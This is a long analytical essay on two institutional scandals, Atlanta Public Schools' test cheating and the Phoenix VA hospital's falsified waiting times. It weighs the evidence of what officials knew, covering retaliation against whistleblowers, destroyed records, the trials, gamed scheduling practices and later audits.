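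Jackie Boyce, a technology specialist, monitored the 2009 CRCT at Perkerson Elementary. He said he saw teachers pointing out answers to pupils, told the principal twice and noted it on the feedback form the state required after each day's testing. He gave the form to Sharon Davis-Williams, who, like Pitts, was one of the district's four area directors. According to Boyce, she did not ask what he had seen, but handed him blank forms and told him to fill them in without the notes, because "they are subject to the open records act", the Georgia law that lets the public request official documents.

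During the same testing period, pupils at a second school shouted to Boyce that their teacher had given them the answers. One child, apparently trying to protect the teacher, said she had only been giving examples. Boyce told the principal. The next day Davis-Williams accused him of coercing the children, and she later put a reprimand in his personnel file that called the allegation "unfounded". He refused to sign it.

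A manager who thought Boyce was mistaken might have reprimanded him in good faith. The rewritten forms are harder to explain this way, because Davis-Williams objected to who might read his notes, not to their accuracy. If Boyce's account is right, it is strong evidence that she wanted to keep the allegation from the public, but weaker evidence that she believed it was true, since an official may fear a newspaper story about a false accusation nearly as much as one about a true one.

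As principal of Harper Archer Middle School, Michael Milstead noticed that pupils with high CRCT scores from elementary school were several grades behind. At a meeting in May 2008 he suggested, without accusing anyone, that elementary and middle school principals work on the problem together. Tamara Cotman, another area director, berated him afterwards and said that some of the principals were very upset. He resigned after she told him that the district no longer needed him. A manager who sincerely believed that the scores reflected learning would have had reason to find the gap puzzling and ask about it. But the other principals may simply have taken the suggestion as an insult to their teaching, and Cotman may have been passing on their annoyance.

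In November 2010, while the state investigation was under way, Cotman opened a principals' meeting by attacking the investigation and warning of the "tricks" to expect in interviews. She handed out forms headed "Go to Hell" and told the principals to write to anyone they resented, including the governor and the investigators. Someone complained anonymously, and on 25 January 2011 a lawyer hired by the district interviewed Jimmye Hawkins, an interim principal. Hawkins wrote to the district's general counsel that she feared retaliation, and the counsel assured her that she was protected. Within hours of the interview, Cotman arrived to inspect Hawkins's school. On 11 February she demoted Hawkins for "poor performance".

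Cotman said the forms were a way to relieve stress, that she had begun the demotion in October and that she had not known about the interview. Other principals supported Hawkins's account of the meeting. The district reinstated Hawkins and moved Cotman, but only after local media reported the story. The meeting later led prosecutors to charge Cotman with influencing a witness, and a jury acquitted her (Maxwell, 2013, *Educator Acquitted in Ga. Cheating Case*).

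Some of the other people in this part of the state report had raised problems unrelated to tests. One was an accountant who lost his job after reporting that $24 million of equipment was missing, and another was a lawyer who had passed on a complaint of discrimination. Their cases support the claim that the district punished people who brought bad news. They also make the punishment of test complaints slightly weaker evidence that the district was knowingly hiding wrongdoing on tests, because an office that treats all its critics badly may punish one without believing that person is right.

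### The Deerwood letter and the missing drafts

In the summer of 2008, eleven pupils at Deerwood Academy got improbably high scores when they retook the CRCT. The Governor's Office of Student Achievement found an unusually high number of wrong-to-right erasures on their papers and concluded that someone had changed their answers. The district hired a lawyer, Penn Payne, to investigate.

On 2 July 2009 Augustine and a colleague showed Payne a draft letter to the state, in which the district claimed her inquiry was complete and had found no evidence of cheating. Payne told them this was wrong because she was still trying to interview key witnesses. She emailed corrections that evening, but Hall signed the letter four days later without them. Payne did not submit her report until 15 July, and officials kept asking for revisions until 20 August. She eventually concluded that nobody had cheated.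 She first saw the signed letter a year later, while preparing to testify at a hearing.

The letter was false when Hall signed it, even though Payne later reached the conclusion it described. Because Hall had already reported that conclusion to the state, the district had a reason to care what Payne concluded. Wilson and colleagues found that Augustine had knowingly let Hall sign a false letter. If so, Hall may not have known it was false.

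A confidential informant told the investigators that Payne's final version was "watered down" and that Few had ordered staff to destroy all the others. Many earlier versions were missing from the files the district handed over, and Payne found some of them on her own computer in June 2011. A former senior official had objected to the destruction and, through a lawyer, accused the district of retaliation in January 2010. The district denied the claim but paid more than $30,000 to settle it.

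Few told the investigators that she had not ordered anyone to destroy documents. UPI (2014) reported that in February 2014 she pleaded guilty to malfeasance in office, a misdemeanour, and said that Hall had ordered her to destroy investigations of suspicious scores. According to the Associated Press, Few testified at the later trial that, from what others told her, she had thought destroying the drafts was legal because they were not final.

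Offices routinely throw away drafts, so the weight of this evidence depends on what these drafts contained, and accounts differ. In Few's account, reported by WSB Radio, the report contained substantial evidence of cheating. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution reported that the prosecution likewise said staff had shredded drafts of an inquiry that found cheating likely. Wilson and colleagues, who had several versions, recorded only that Payne found no cheating and that the district's changes put it in a better light. Whoever destroyed the drafts was hiding a finding of cheating if the drafts contained one that the final version left out. If the versions differed mainly in tone, that person may have been hiding how heavily the district had edited a supposedly independent report.

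### The complaint log and the two experts

In spring 2009 a reporter at the Atlanta Journal-Constitution asked the district for all its complaints of testing misconduct over three school years. The staff kept a computer log of such complaints, but some of the files on it were missing, and Few told them to make a new list without those files. She then told them to leave out others she did not want to release. When someone objected, "We can't do that," Few replied that this was what she wanted and what they were going to do, and ordered them to destroy the old log. This is again the informant's account, which the investigators said they had verified through several sources. The reporter already knew of complaints that were not on the new list, and after months of questions the district produced most of the files.

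If the account is right, Few had heard that the plan was illegal before she carried it out. But the informant said Few withheld the files because they made the district "look bad", as it had investigated some complaints poorly and punished some wrongdoing lightly. She could have been embarrassed about that without believing that cheating was widespread.

When the newspaper questioned Atlanta's score gains in autumn 2009, Hall announced that two experts would examine them and that the district would publish both reports. Douglas Reeves, a specialist in teaching methods, spent 30 to 45 minutes in each school, watched no lessons and wrote favourably about what he had heard. The district published his report on its website. Andrew Porter, a dean at the University of Pennsylvania, analysed the scores and got almost the same results as the newspaper. He wrote that cheating "could be one explanation"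 and offered no other. The district did not publish his report.

Hall had discussed Porter's draft with him by telephone. In May 2010 she acknowledged receiving the final version and said she would read it. She later told the investigators that she had deleted it. When the newspaper asked for the report in July, a district official replied that the district had no copy. Augustine later said she had found a draft in an unopened email.

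Before she knew what either expert would conclude, Hall promised to publish both reports, but the district published only the one that supported it. The most likely reason is Porter's findings, since a general dislike of publicity would have applied to both reports. This implies that Hall knew a respected expert considered cheating a possible explanation for the scores, but not that she agreed with him.

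### "Deniability"

The district's general counsel, Veleter Mazyck, told the investigators that one of her main duties was to give Hall "deniability". They took her to mean that she shielded Hall from responsibility for difficult decisions. Michael Bowers, one of the three investigators, told Courthouse News that nothing in the inquiry had shocked them more.

In an office that gives the superintendent deniability, staff may keep things from her because she would rather not know. In that case, the fact that they didn't tell her is poor evidence that she would have objected or that they deceived her.

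Deniability also adds a third possibility about Hall's state of mind. She may have known about the cheating, sincerely believed in the scores, or suspected the truth and avoided finding out, which lawyers call wilful blindness. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the three are equally likely at first. A superintendent who knows, or who suspects and avoids the truth, withholds an awkward report 60% of the time, and a sincere one does so 10% of the time. If she withholds a report, the probability that she knew and the probability that she suspected and avoided the truth each rise from 33% to 46%, and the probability that she was sincere falls to 8%.

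If the only possibilities were knowledge and sincere belief, the same percentages would have put the probability of knowledge at 86%. The possibility of arranged ignorance weakens the inference from hiding to knowing, but the hiding is still strong evidence against sincere belief. Other evidence would be needed to tell knowledge from avoidance, and some of what is known about Hall fits avoidance well. According to the witnesses and Hall herself, she left Dukes's report unopened, deleted Porter's and often said she would not believe in cheating without direct proof.

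There is also some evidence of sincerity. After the state released its erasure results in 2010, Augustine had a researcher prepare a chart comparing each school's average erasures with the change in its scores since 2008. Hall, Augustine and an outside consultant told the investigators that they believed the chart showed cheating was not widespread, but admitted that it meant nothing if staff had also cheated in 2008. Hall showed the chart to the principals of the suspect schools but kept the state's class-by-class results from them because, she said, she did not want to taint a coming inquiry, a concern that should also have applied to the chart.

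Wilson and colleagues concluded that Hall and her senior staff "knew, or should have known" about the cheating. This wording covers all three possibilities. "Should have known" concerns Hall's duties, not her state of mind, so it would apply even if she had believed every score. The investigators were more definite about Pitts, finding that he knew of cheating at Parks, discouraged teachers from complaining about Waller and advised them not to cooperate with the state.

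Hall's lawyer denied that Hall or her staff "knew or should have known of any allegedly widespread cheating" (Samuels, 2011, *State Investigation Reveals Widespread Cheating in Atlanta Schools*). Hall testified that she knew nothing about the cheating and still believed that nobody had orchestrated it centrally. "The superintendent is accountable, but the superintendent is not responsible," she added. She had received tens of thousands of dollars in bonuses that depended on the scores.

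### How the silence broke

In 2010 the commission set up by the school board sent the accounting firm KPMG into 58 schools to question teachers about the test, and nobody confessed. The special investigators later conducted more than 2,100 interviews about the same test, and 82 people confessed. The lack of confessions in the first round was therefore little indication of how many people had cheated.

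Several things had changed between the two rounds. Governor Perdue's direction that honest teachers should not face prosecution now applied, and his successor, Governor Deal, repeated it. State agents took part in the interviews and monitored some telephone calls. The investigators could also show teachers the erasure results for their own classes. KPMG could not, because the district had never given it the state's analysis. Hall's chief of staff also thought KPMG's questions were too superficial to produce confessions. With so many changes, there is no way to tell how much effect the governors' promise had by itself.

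Staff remained very afraid despite the promise. KPMG's interviewers had noted that staff feared losing their jobs if they reported violations or missed targets. Bowers recalled that one woman fainted while giving evidence to the state and that others asked to hold a Bible. Dukes came forward by calling Bowers.

Reporting wrongdoing could also serve the district's image. Four days after the commission named 108 educators for further inquiry, Hall referred them to the state's licensing body without investigating them. In most cases the only evidence was a high score on Caveon's statistical index. Nobody the investigators spoke to at the district could explain the index. Mazyck, Few and the chief of staff acknowledged that public relations had played a part in the decision to refer the educators.

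The state report's total of 178 educators needs some care because it includes 38 principals who, the investigators wrote, "either were involved with, or should have known" about the cheating. Six of the principals had refused to answer questions, which Georgia law lets an investigator treat as an implied admission in civil cases but not criminal ones. The district later gave four of the 38 administrative jobs because its own inquiry had not found enough evidence against them, according to the Atlanta Journal-Constitution. One of the four had refused to answer any of the state's questions. Their lawyers said the investigators had misused the statistics, and one said teachers told pupils to mark answers they knew were wrong and erase them later. Bowers replied that strong statistical evidence was enough to hold a principal responsible.

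### The racketeering trial

In March 2013 a grand jury indicted 35 educators, including Hall. The main charge was conspiracy under Georgia's Racketeer Influenced and Corrupt Organizations Act (RICO), a law designed for organised crime. Education Week (2017) reported that prosecutors used the law because some educators had received bonuses and raises based on false scores. The special investigators had thought that bonuses did little to make people cheat, but educators could still have profited from a fraud they joined out of fear.

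Many defendants then made deals. Two teachers agreed to testify for the prosecution, according to the Associated Press' *2 more educators enter pleas in APS test-cheating case* (2013). Maxwell's *More Guilty Pleas Entered in Atlanta Cheating Case* (2014) reported that six more defendants pleaded guilty to lesser charges in return for their cooperation. The judge, Jerry Baxter, promised the others a fair trial but warned of "severe consequences" if it went badly for them, according to GACE's *Six enter guilty pleas in APS test-cheating case*. Of the 35 defendants, 21 pleaded guilty and two, including Hall, died before trial. Hall had pleaded not guilty, but no jury decided what she knew because she was too ill with cancer to stand trial and died on 2 March 2015.

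The other twelve went on trial in September 2014. Defence lawyers argued that the defendants were pawns in a scheme run by their superiors, Education Week (2015) reported. On 1 April 2015 the jury convicted eleven of racketeering and acquitted the twelfth, a teacher, of all charges. Baxter sentenced the three area directors, Davis-Williams, Cotman and Pitts, to 20 years, including seven in prison, more than the state had recommended, according to the Atlanta Journal-Constitution. He later cut the seven years to three. Six others received prison terms of one or two years. The last two gave up their right to appeal and received lighter sentences, one serving weekends in jail and the other home confinement.

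Cotman and Angela Williamson, a fourth-grade teacher, were the first to appeal. They were also the first to go to prison, in October 2018, after the U.S. Supreme Court declined to hear their case (Education Week, 2018). Dana Evans, a former principal, lost her appeals, but in 2022 Baxter dropped her prison term and halved her community service, according to FOX 5 Atlanta's *Prison time cut for educator convicted in Atlanta Public Schools cheating trial*.

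The case ended in July 2024. The last five defendants, including Davis-Williams and Pitts, apologised to the children of Atlanta and gave up their appeals, and the court dropped their prison sentences. They remained on probation and still owed community service. Baxter said the settlement should have come ten years earlier, the Atlanta Journal-Constitution reported. No appeals are left, and the 2015 verdicts still stand in 2026.

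### Testimony in return for leniency

Shani Robinson, who taught first grade at Dunbar Elementary, was among the last five and has always said that she did not cheat. According to *The Case of Shani Robinson, Wrongly Accused of Cheating in Atlanta* (Ravitch, 2024), prosecutors offered to drop every charge if she confessed or turned someone else in. She refused, and believes that somebody else named her to escape punishment. Evans made a similar complaint to 11Alive, saying that the people who really cheated at her school went free while she was convicted.

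When a plea deal can depend on evidence against somebody else, an accusation is weaker evidence, because defendants have a reason to name colleagues whether or not those colleagues did anything. The governors' promise carried less of this risk because the governors asked teachers for the truth, including about themselves. But a teacher relying on the promise could still gain sympathy by blaming a superior.

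The published accounts rely mainly on Few for the claim that Hall ordered the records destroyed. The informant, the former official's complaint and the missing drafts all support Few's admission that she had staff destroy records, but none of them shows that Hall gave the order. Hall died without answering the claim in court. Few had denied the whole matter in 2011, originally faced two felony charges and had a strong motive to say the decision came from above her.

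Ravitch, a historian of education, also argues that Robinson had no motive, since first-grade scores did not affect the district's ratings and carried no rewards or punishments. This point is reasonable but perhaps not decisive, since the district's own targets covered every grade and teachers elsewhere said they had cheated because a principal expected it.

Critics object to the charge as well as the evidence. Ravitch quotes two Atlanta lawyers who called the case "a textbook example of overcriminalization", and other supporters of the defendants thought that losing their jobs would have been punishment enough. Robinson told WSB Radio that she had faced 25 years in prison. An innocent person might well admit to a minor offence to avoid a sentence that long, so the guilty pleas are weaker evidence of guilt.

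Fani Willis, the lead prosecutor, answered that "real harm came to Atlanta children from the defendants' conduct", the Atlanta Journal-Constitution reported when an appeals court upheld Evans's conviction. This is a good reply to people who regard the cheating as a technical offence, but not to those who doubt the witnesses' reliability. The better reply to them is that the jury heard months of evidence and did not convict everyone. At the last hearing, another prosecutor stressed that the settlement was not a plea deal and that the jury's verdict stood.

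The settlement required the five to accept that the evidence had been sufficient for the jury's verdict. FOX 5 Atlanta's *Atlanta Public Schools cheating scandal* reproduces their apologies, which fell short of confessions. Robinson took "full responsibility" and regretted "any testing irregularities" on her pupils' tests, but did not say she had changed any answers. Davis-Williams said her confidence in the district's procedures had been misplaced. Pitts, who according to state investigators had known about the cheating at Parks, said, "I should have known cheating was occurring." Baxter called some of the apologies "a little squishy". All five apologized to stay out of prison, so their statements are weak evidence of what they knew in 2009.

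## The Phoenix VA hospital: unofficial lists and false waiting times

Changing a wrong test answer to the right one is always deliberate, but a clerk could record a false waiting time by mistake. At hospitals run by the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), the waiting time often depended on a date that the clerk had to ask for, understand correctly and type in. The fullest account of the Phoenix hospital's figures is *Review of Alleged Patient Deaths, Patient Wait Times, and Scheduling Practices* (2014), by the VA's internal watchdog, the Office of Inspector General. After whistleblowers alleged that veterans had died while waiting for care, the office's staff interviewed over 200 people and reviewed more than a million emails.

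### How VA counted a wait

The VA wanted its clinics to see patients within 14 days and wrote this goal into employees' performance contracts. For established patients (those a clinic had seen in the past two years), it measured the wait from the "desired date" to the day of the appointment. The desired date was the day the patient or doctor wanted the appointment. A June 2010 VA directive required clerks to ask patients for the first day they would like to be seen, regardless of which slots were free. If a patient then accepted a later day, the clerk was not to change the desired date to match.

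Suppose a veteran asks to come on 5 March and sees the doctor in the first free slot, on 20 April. The actual wait is 46 days, however the clerk records it. If the clerk enters 20 April as the desired date, the reported wait is 0 days. If the clerk records 5 March correctly but later cancels the booking and rebooks the same slot with a desired date of 10 April, the reported wait falls from 46 days to 10, which meets the goal.

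VA began counting a new patient's wait only when a clerk created the appointment. If the clinic had no room, the clerk had to add the patient to the Electronic Wait List, and VA counted the wait from the date of that entry. VA had introduced this list in 2002 because its waiting time figures missed people who did not yet have an appointment, some of whom were on handwritten lists. The 2010 directive banned the use of paper lists and spreadsheets to keep track of waiting patients.

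A new patient's reported wait could therefore shrink without any false entry in the computer. If a veteran phones on 5 March, the request stays on paper until 10 April, and a clerk then books an appointment for 20 April, the reported wait is 10 days because it leaves out the first 36.

### What the schedulers said they did

The investigators interviewed 79 Phoenix staff involved in scheduling, but did not put every question to all of them.

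| Practice | Staff asked | Staff who described it |
|---|---|---|
| Basing the desired date on the next free slot or the doctor's availability | 40 | 30 |
| "Fixing" waits of more than 14 days, or being told to | 34 | 11 |
| Printing out appointment requests, or receiving the printouts | 55 | 28 |

In the first practice, a clerk found an open slot, asked whether it suited the veteran, exited the scheduling program and then entered the slot's date as the veteran's desired date. In the 2013 fiscal year, 66% of primary care appointments for established patients had a recorded wait of 0 days.

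This was the most common of the three practices, but it is the weakest evidence of cynical gaming. Ten of the 30 said that someone had taught them to do it this way, and only about 53% of the hospital's primary care schedulers had completed the compulsory training. VA's own auditors later found that no other health system used a desired date, and that using one was hard to reconcile with the normal practice of agreeing on one of the available days. A clerk who asks "Is 20 April all right?" and hears "yes" could honestly believe that 20 April is the day the patient wants.

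The "fixes" are harder to explain this way. Supervisors told schedulers to check a report of their appointments for waits of more than 14 days. The schedulers then kept each appointment's date and changed only the date from which the wait was counted. Seven of the 11 described making a new booking on top of the old one, which erased the original desired date and left no record of a cancellation.

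Scheduling supervisors said the report was for correcting errors, and some of its dates may have been wrong. But errors would make some waits look too short and others too long, and staff who check only long waits will correct only the second kind. One supervisor admitted telling schedulers to change the desired date so that waits were under 14 days. Schedulers who did this had reason to know that the new date was not the one the patient wanted.

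Some doctors also knew how to game the measure. In October 2012 James Felicetta, a senior physician, emailed a colleague telling her to make sure clerks never used the "next available" function, which he called "a killer on the 98% performance standard". He told her to give every patient a time frame instead, such as one or two months, which would become the desired date, and to discharge as many patients as she could. None of this required a false entry, because a doctor is entitled to decide when a patient should return. But his email justified the advice by the performance standard and did not mention what patients needed, which suggests he knew that meeting the standard was different from meeting those needs.

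### Patients missing from the official list

In April 2014, about 1,400 veterans were on the Phoenix VA hospital's Electronic Wait List for primary care. The VA Office of Inspector General found over 3,500 more who were waiting for an appointment but were not on that list. Many of them were on what the investigators called unofficial lists.

The largest of these lists was a report that VA's computers generated automatically, naming newly enrolled veterans who had asked for an appointment. At Phoenix it listed about 1,800 people, and nearly 1,700 of them had been on it for more than 30 days because the scheduling department did not use it to contact anyone. About 600 more veterans were on printouts of calls to the hospital's telephone helpline, and 307 had referrals to primary care that nobody had yet acted on. The hospital had also closed the urology referrals of 339 veterans without working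 out how they would get care. Managers knew about many of these documents, but that does not show whether anyone meant to hide them.

The printouts came from a change in procedure. Before February 2013, enrolment staff booked a new patient's first appointment themselves, however far off it was. The hospital then stopped them booking these appointments and had them give new patients the helpline's number instead. Helpline staff could not book appointments either, so they printed out the caller's details. Only about three people regularly collected the printouts and added the names to the official list. Clinics kept printouts too, and staff described leaving them in their desks for days or weeks. When a management analyst asked about such printouts in April 2013, one scheduler said she had roughly 200.

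When a veteran had to wait six months under the old system, the appointment was booked six months ahead, which made the hospital look bad. Under the new system, the veteran's name might instead be on a sheet of paper in a drawer, and the wait did not affect the hospital's figures.

At least one error in the hospital's favour seems to have been innocent. In April 2014 VA's national database showed fewer than 300 people on Phoenix's official list, while the hospital's own system showed about 1,400. VA staff traced the gap to a data entry problem and fixed it the day after the hospital reported it.

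### The "Wildly Important Goal"

In 2013 the hospital's director, Sharon Helman, set what she called a "Wildly Important Goal" for primary care. She wanted every doctor's third-next available appointment, the third open slot, to be no more than seven days away. Many private clinics use this measure because the first two openings may only be recent cancellations. Posters showed each clinic's progress, and primary care doctors' performance pay depended partly on the result. In July 2013 Helman told staff that progress had been "extraordinary". She then changed the goal to seeing more than 40% of new patients within 14 days of the date their appointment was created.

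Her self-assessment for the year made three main claims about waiting times, which the investigators checked.

| Helman's claim | What the investigators found |
|---|---|
| The third-next available appointment for new patients fell from 338 days away to 22 | No data supported the 338; an internal report showed a fall from 231 to about 24 |
| 86% of primary care patients were seen within 7 days of the desired date | About 59% |
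| 50% of new patients were seen within 14 days | About 16% in August 2013, the month behind the claim, and 13% over the year |

The percentages on the right are estimates from samples. The 59% comes from only 80 appointments, but its 90% confidence interval, roughly 50% to 68%, is still far below 86%. The samples also included only patients who had been seen, so they left out everyone still waiting.

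The average wait for the third-next available appointment did fall, because doctors had more open slots. In late 2012 staff began cancelling new patients' appointments that were more than 90 days away, planning to share 2,501 patients among 43 doctors and other providers and see them sooner. This brought the average down from 231 days to about 129. At the end of March 2014, 544 of these patients had still not had a primary care appointment. Between February and May 2013 the average fell again, from 111 days to about 18, while schedulers were holding requests on paper. Those requests did not take up slots, so the next open slot looked closer. The average reached its lowest point, about 12 days, in August 2013, when about 1,200 veterans were on the official wait list.

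For the second claim, most of the gap between 86% and 59% came from incorrect desired dates. The third claim's gap, between 50% and 16%, came mostly from the delay between a veteran's request and the creation of the appointment, because the investigators counted from the request. The 50% may therefore have been correct by the definition Helman used, although a new patient could learn almost nothing from it about how long they would wait.

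In February 2014 Christopher Burke, the chief of primary care, suggested how the share of new patients seen within 14 days could have risen without anyone gaming it. He thought clerks had been so slow to take names off the official wait list that they only filled slots in the next 30 days or so, which meant many of the appointments they made were less than 14 days away. When the clerks became more efficient and booked further ahead, the share fell from 50% to 35%. Burke had also asked whether anyone had told clerks to avoid bookings beyond 14 days, and the answer was no.

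Even so, Burke doubted the figure. When a doctor at VA's hospital system in the Pacific islands asked how Phoenix had cut its waits for new patients from 238 days to 7, Burke wrote to a colleague, "Can I just say smoke and mirrors?"

Helman had also been warned. In July 2013 a programme analyst objected to calling the goal a success when veterans spent weeks on the wait list before anyone created their appointment. An ethics consultation at the hospital then recommended publishing the number of people on the list alongside the results. Helman received this recommendation, but the hospital did not publish the number at the time because, according to an email from its nurse executive, some clinics were still introducing the list. It is therefore hard to believe she didn't know what the measure left out, though she may still have believed that access was improving. Her rating for the year earned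 her a 1.5% pay rise and an award of $8,495, both of which VA later took back.

### What headquarters already knew

VA's headquarters had described many of these practices four years before the scandal. In April 2010 William Schoenhard, a senior official there, wrote to the directors of VA's regional networks that some hospitals were using "gaming strategies" to improve their scores. He told them to find and eliminate such practices, and attached a list that a working group had drawn up. VA's standard at the time was 30 days, and the tricks on the list included these:

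- A clerk looks up the next free slot, leaves the program, starts again and enters that day as the desired date.
- Staff book a new patient without telling them. When the patient fails to turn up, staff rebook and the clock restarts.
- A clinic opens its diary only 30 days ahead and tells anyone who needs a later appointment to call back another month.
- Staff block a slot with a made-up "test patient" and cancel it when they want to put a real patient there.
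- A specialist clinic that is full cancels a referral and asks the doctor to send it again later.

The first item is almost exactly what staff in Phoenix described in 2014. The list also included ways to catch each trick, such as comparing the desired date with the date in the doctor's notes. It included advice to check any clinic that met the 30-day standard while fully booked for the next 30 days, with the caveat that such a clinic might legitimately be opening for extra hours or paying for patients to go elsewhere.

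The memorandum proves that headquarters understood the methods. It did not name the hospitals using them, but other documents did point to Phoenix. In 2008 VA OIG found that altering appointments to avoid waits of more than 30 days had been an accepted practice there, and that some employees were still doing it. In January 2012 the regional office reported that Phoenix was using incorrect desired dates and failing to put patients on the official list. A team it sent back in May 2013 found that the hospital still had not fully adopted the rules. The team also said that the assistant chief of the scheduling department had limited its review by watching it so closely. A clerk in 2014 could plausibly say that nobody had explained the desired date, but Helman could not, because the regional office's 2012 report had included a request that the hospital's director make sure staff recorded it accurately.

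In 2007 the inspector general recommended that VA close the gap in how it counted new patients' waits, either by creating appointments within seven days of a request or by going back to counting from the desired date. VA headquarters did not agree, and the following year it rejected all nine recommendations from an audit of alleged manipulation in another region.

The 2010 directive required every hospital director to certify each year that the hospital was following the scheduling rules. In May 2013 headquarters waived the requirement for that year. An official who was present said that directors had strongly resisted signing because they worried that the inspector general might later find the results inaccurate. Their resistance is good evidence that they doubted their own records and that headquarters knew this. It is weak evidence that they had ordered any gaming, since an honest director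 with poorly trained clerks might well have had the same worry.

Hospitals assessed themselves using a checklist. Phoenix reported that it was identifying and avoiding inappropriate scheduling practices, as did 114 of the 127 other facilities that replied.

### The national picture

By August 2014 the inspector general's office had opened investigations at 93 VA sites and received about 445 allegations about places other than Phoenix. It found that staff at many facilities were entering the next free date as the desired date, rebooking appointments to shorten the recorded wait, keeping paper lists and cancelling referrals without a proper medical review. By then it had confirmed only one facility where managers had told schedulers to cancel and rebook appointments.

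VA did its own audit of 731 facilities in May and June 2014. Of the scheduling staff interviewed, 13% said that a supervisor or someone else had told them to enter a desired date other than the one the veteran had asked for. The auditors heard of at least one such case at 76% of facilities. They also found that 8% of staff said they used something other than the official list or scheduling software, and at least one person reported this at 70% of facilities.

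The two figures are compatible with scattered bad instructions as well as with organised gaming at some hospitals, so the 76% doesn't establish that managers at three quarters of VA's facilities were running a scheme. If the auditors had interviewed ten schedulers at each facility (an invented number), and the 13% were spread at random around the country, the chance of finding at least one of them at any given facility would be 1 − 0.87¹⁰, or about 75%. However, staff were answering questions from their own employer, and some may have kept quiet. VA OIG also noted that nobody had independently verified the audit's results.

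The audit put much of the blame on the target. It concluded that VA did not have enough appointment slots to see new patients within 14 days, and that imposing the goal without first checking what it would take was a failure of leadership. This also matters in judging the clerks, because honest work could not have met the target. For the same reason, headquarters should have been more suspicious of hospitals that reported meeting it than of those that reported missing it.

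### The measure after 2014

The acting VA secretary removed the 14-day goal from performance contracts soon after the inspector general's interim report in May 2014. This reduced the reward for gaming, but staff still had to choose the date to count from, and many kept choosing the wrong one.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, followed 180 newly enrolled veterans at six VA medical centres. According to Federal News Network's *GAO's veteran wait time reports differ vastly from VA's*, 120 of them received care, after average waits of 22 to 71 days. The scheduling system recorded waits of 0 days for 65 of the 120, according to passages of GAO's report quoted by TheBlaze (2016). GAO also found 15 appointments for which schedulers had wrongly revised the "preferred date", VA's new term for the desired date.

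A later inspector general's audit covered new patients' appointments in one region in 2017. Becker's Hospital Review's *VA inaccurately recorded 38% of new patient wait times* reported that the errors made those waits look about 15 days shorter than they were. Staff had typically counted from a preferred date, or from the appointment itself, instead of the date the doctor considered medically appropriate. The auditors found that 18% of new patients had waited more than 30 days, compared with 10% in VA's own data, according to Fierce Healthcare's *VA audit finds continued issues with wait times*. By then, veterans facing long waits could qualify for private care at VA's expense, so an understated wait could keep a patient from getting it.

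In 2022 VA OIG found that VA had published waiting times calculated by different methods and from inconsistent start dates, without making this clear to the public. This time OIG found no evidence that VA intended to mislead, U.S. Medicine reported.

VA now counts the wait for a referral from the "file entry date", the day a doctor makes the request. The standard is 20 days for primary and mental health care and 28 days for specialist care. This removes the main weakness of the desired date, because a clerk can no longer shorten the recorded wait by entering a later preference.

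VA still uses the old date for another purpose, to help decide who may get care outside VA. Doctors record this "patient indicated date", the day on which they and the patient agree that care should happen. If it is more than 28 days after a request for specialist care, the veteran does not qualify on grounds of waiting time, even if the first VA appointment is 100 days away.

In March 2024 leaders of the VA hospital in Omaha set this field to 29 days by default, one day past the limit. VA OIG's *A Prohibited Default in the Clinically Indicated Date Field* (2025) found that regional and national officials had already told the hospital's director and chief of staff that such a default was not allowed. The two leaders argued that doctors were asking for earlier dates than patients' conditions required, which sent people to private clinics when the hospital had room for them. They kept the default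 for five weeks, including 19 days after the region told them to remove it. They plainly knew the rule, but they gave the order by email and defended it openly, so they may have believed that breaking it did patients no harm. In November 2024 VA stated explicitly that staff must not fill in the date automatically.

The most recent national audit suggests that long waits now appear in VA's records more often than they are hidden. VA OIG's *Audit of Consult Timeliness for VA and Community Care* (2026) examined referrals from the last three months of 2024 and found that 51% of those within VA missed the standard for receiving care. A further check of referrals from November 2025 to January 2026 found that the problems persisted. If staff were still setting waits to zero on the scale of Phoenix, far fewer referrals would probably have missed the standard. However, the audit measured how late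 care was and did not test the average waits that VA publishes.

Some of patients' waiting time still goes unrecorded because it comes before the VA starts measuring. In February 2026, VA OIG (2026) reported that 13 of 15 facilities it sampled lacked key data on telephone calls for specialist care, such as how long callers waited and how many hung up. In a separate review of 420 enrolment applications, VA OIG found that staff had not kept or date-stamped 14%, so nobody could tell whether those applications had been handled promptly. The scheduling software also causes errors. Almost all VA hospitals still use a system more than 30 years old, and staff must open several programs to book one appointment, according to *Veterans Health Care*, GAO testimony by Harris (2026).

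Outsiders continue to question the waiting times VA publishes. *Overall VA Wait Times Are Getting Worse Since DOGE*, a report by the Vet Voice Foundation, an advocacy group critical of recent staff cuts, describes how researchers posed as patients and called VA. They found significant gaps between the waits posted online and those staff told them. Government Executive (2026) analysed waits for new patients and found that only 7% of facilities met the 28-day goal for neurology. A VA spokesperson said this analysis relied on incomplete data and ignored existing patients, who make up most of the patients VA sees, but the department did not release the fuller data.

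## Phoenix: what the whistleblowers said and what investigators found about intent

Samuel Foote, a doctor who ran one of the Phoenix VA's outpatient clinics from 1994 to 2013, wrote four letters to VA's inspector general. He described them to Congress in September 2014, at a hearing transcribed in the House Committee on Veterans' Affairs' *Scheduling Manipulation and Veteran Deaths in Phoenix* (2015). The first, in February 2011, concerned an earlier hospital director, who was on leave within two weeks and later resigned to avoid dismissal. The second, in April 2013, accused the head of the scheduling department of running a hostile workplace. As far as Foote could tell, the inspector general only forwarded it to the regional director, who oversaw the hospital.

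In October 2013 Foote wrote that the hospital had a secret waiting list and that ten people on it had died. Inspectors spent a week in Phoenix that December. By then Foote's colleagues had found a summary showing that 22 patients had come off the list because they had died, but the colleagues had only two of the names. Foote said he offered to fax or post the names but was never given a working fax number or an address. In February 2014, after weeks without an answer, he sent a fourth letter and copied it to anyone he thought might help. A friend then suggested contacting the House Committee on Veterans' Affairs, and the story became national news after the committee's hearing on 9 April.

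Foote said he was reluctant to go public but did so because several people had told him nothing else would bring an investigation. He had retired in December 2013, so the hospital could no longer demote him, but it could still demote employees who complained while working there.

### What happened to employees who complained

Katherine Mitchell, a doctor who helped run the emergency department, began warning her superiors in 2009 that it needed more staff and better training. She lost her role in running the department. In 2014 VA's own medical inspectors found that she was right and that the lapses were a significant risk to public health and safety. The hospital started training its nurses and improving the department's staffing only after that. In September 2015 VA had still not disciplined any of the officials responsible, according to the Office of Special Counsel's *VA Needs to Improve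 Internal Accountability in Whistleblower Cases* (2015).

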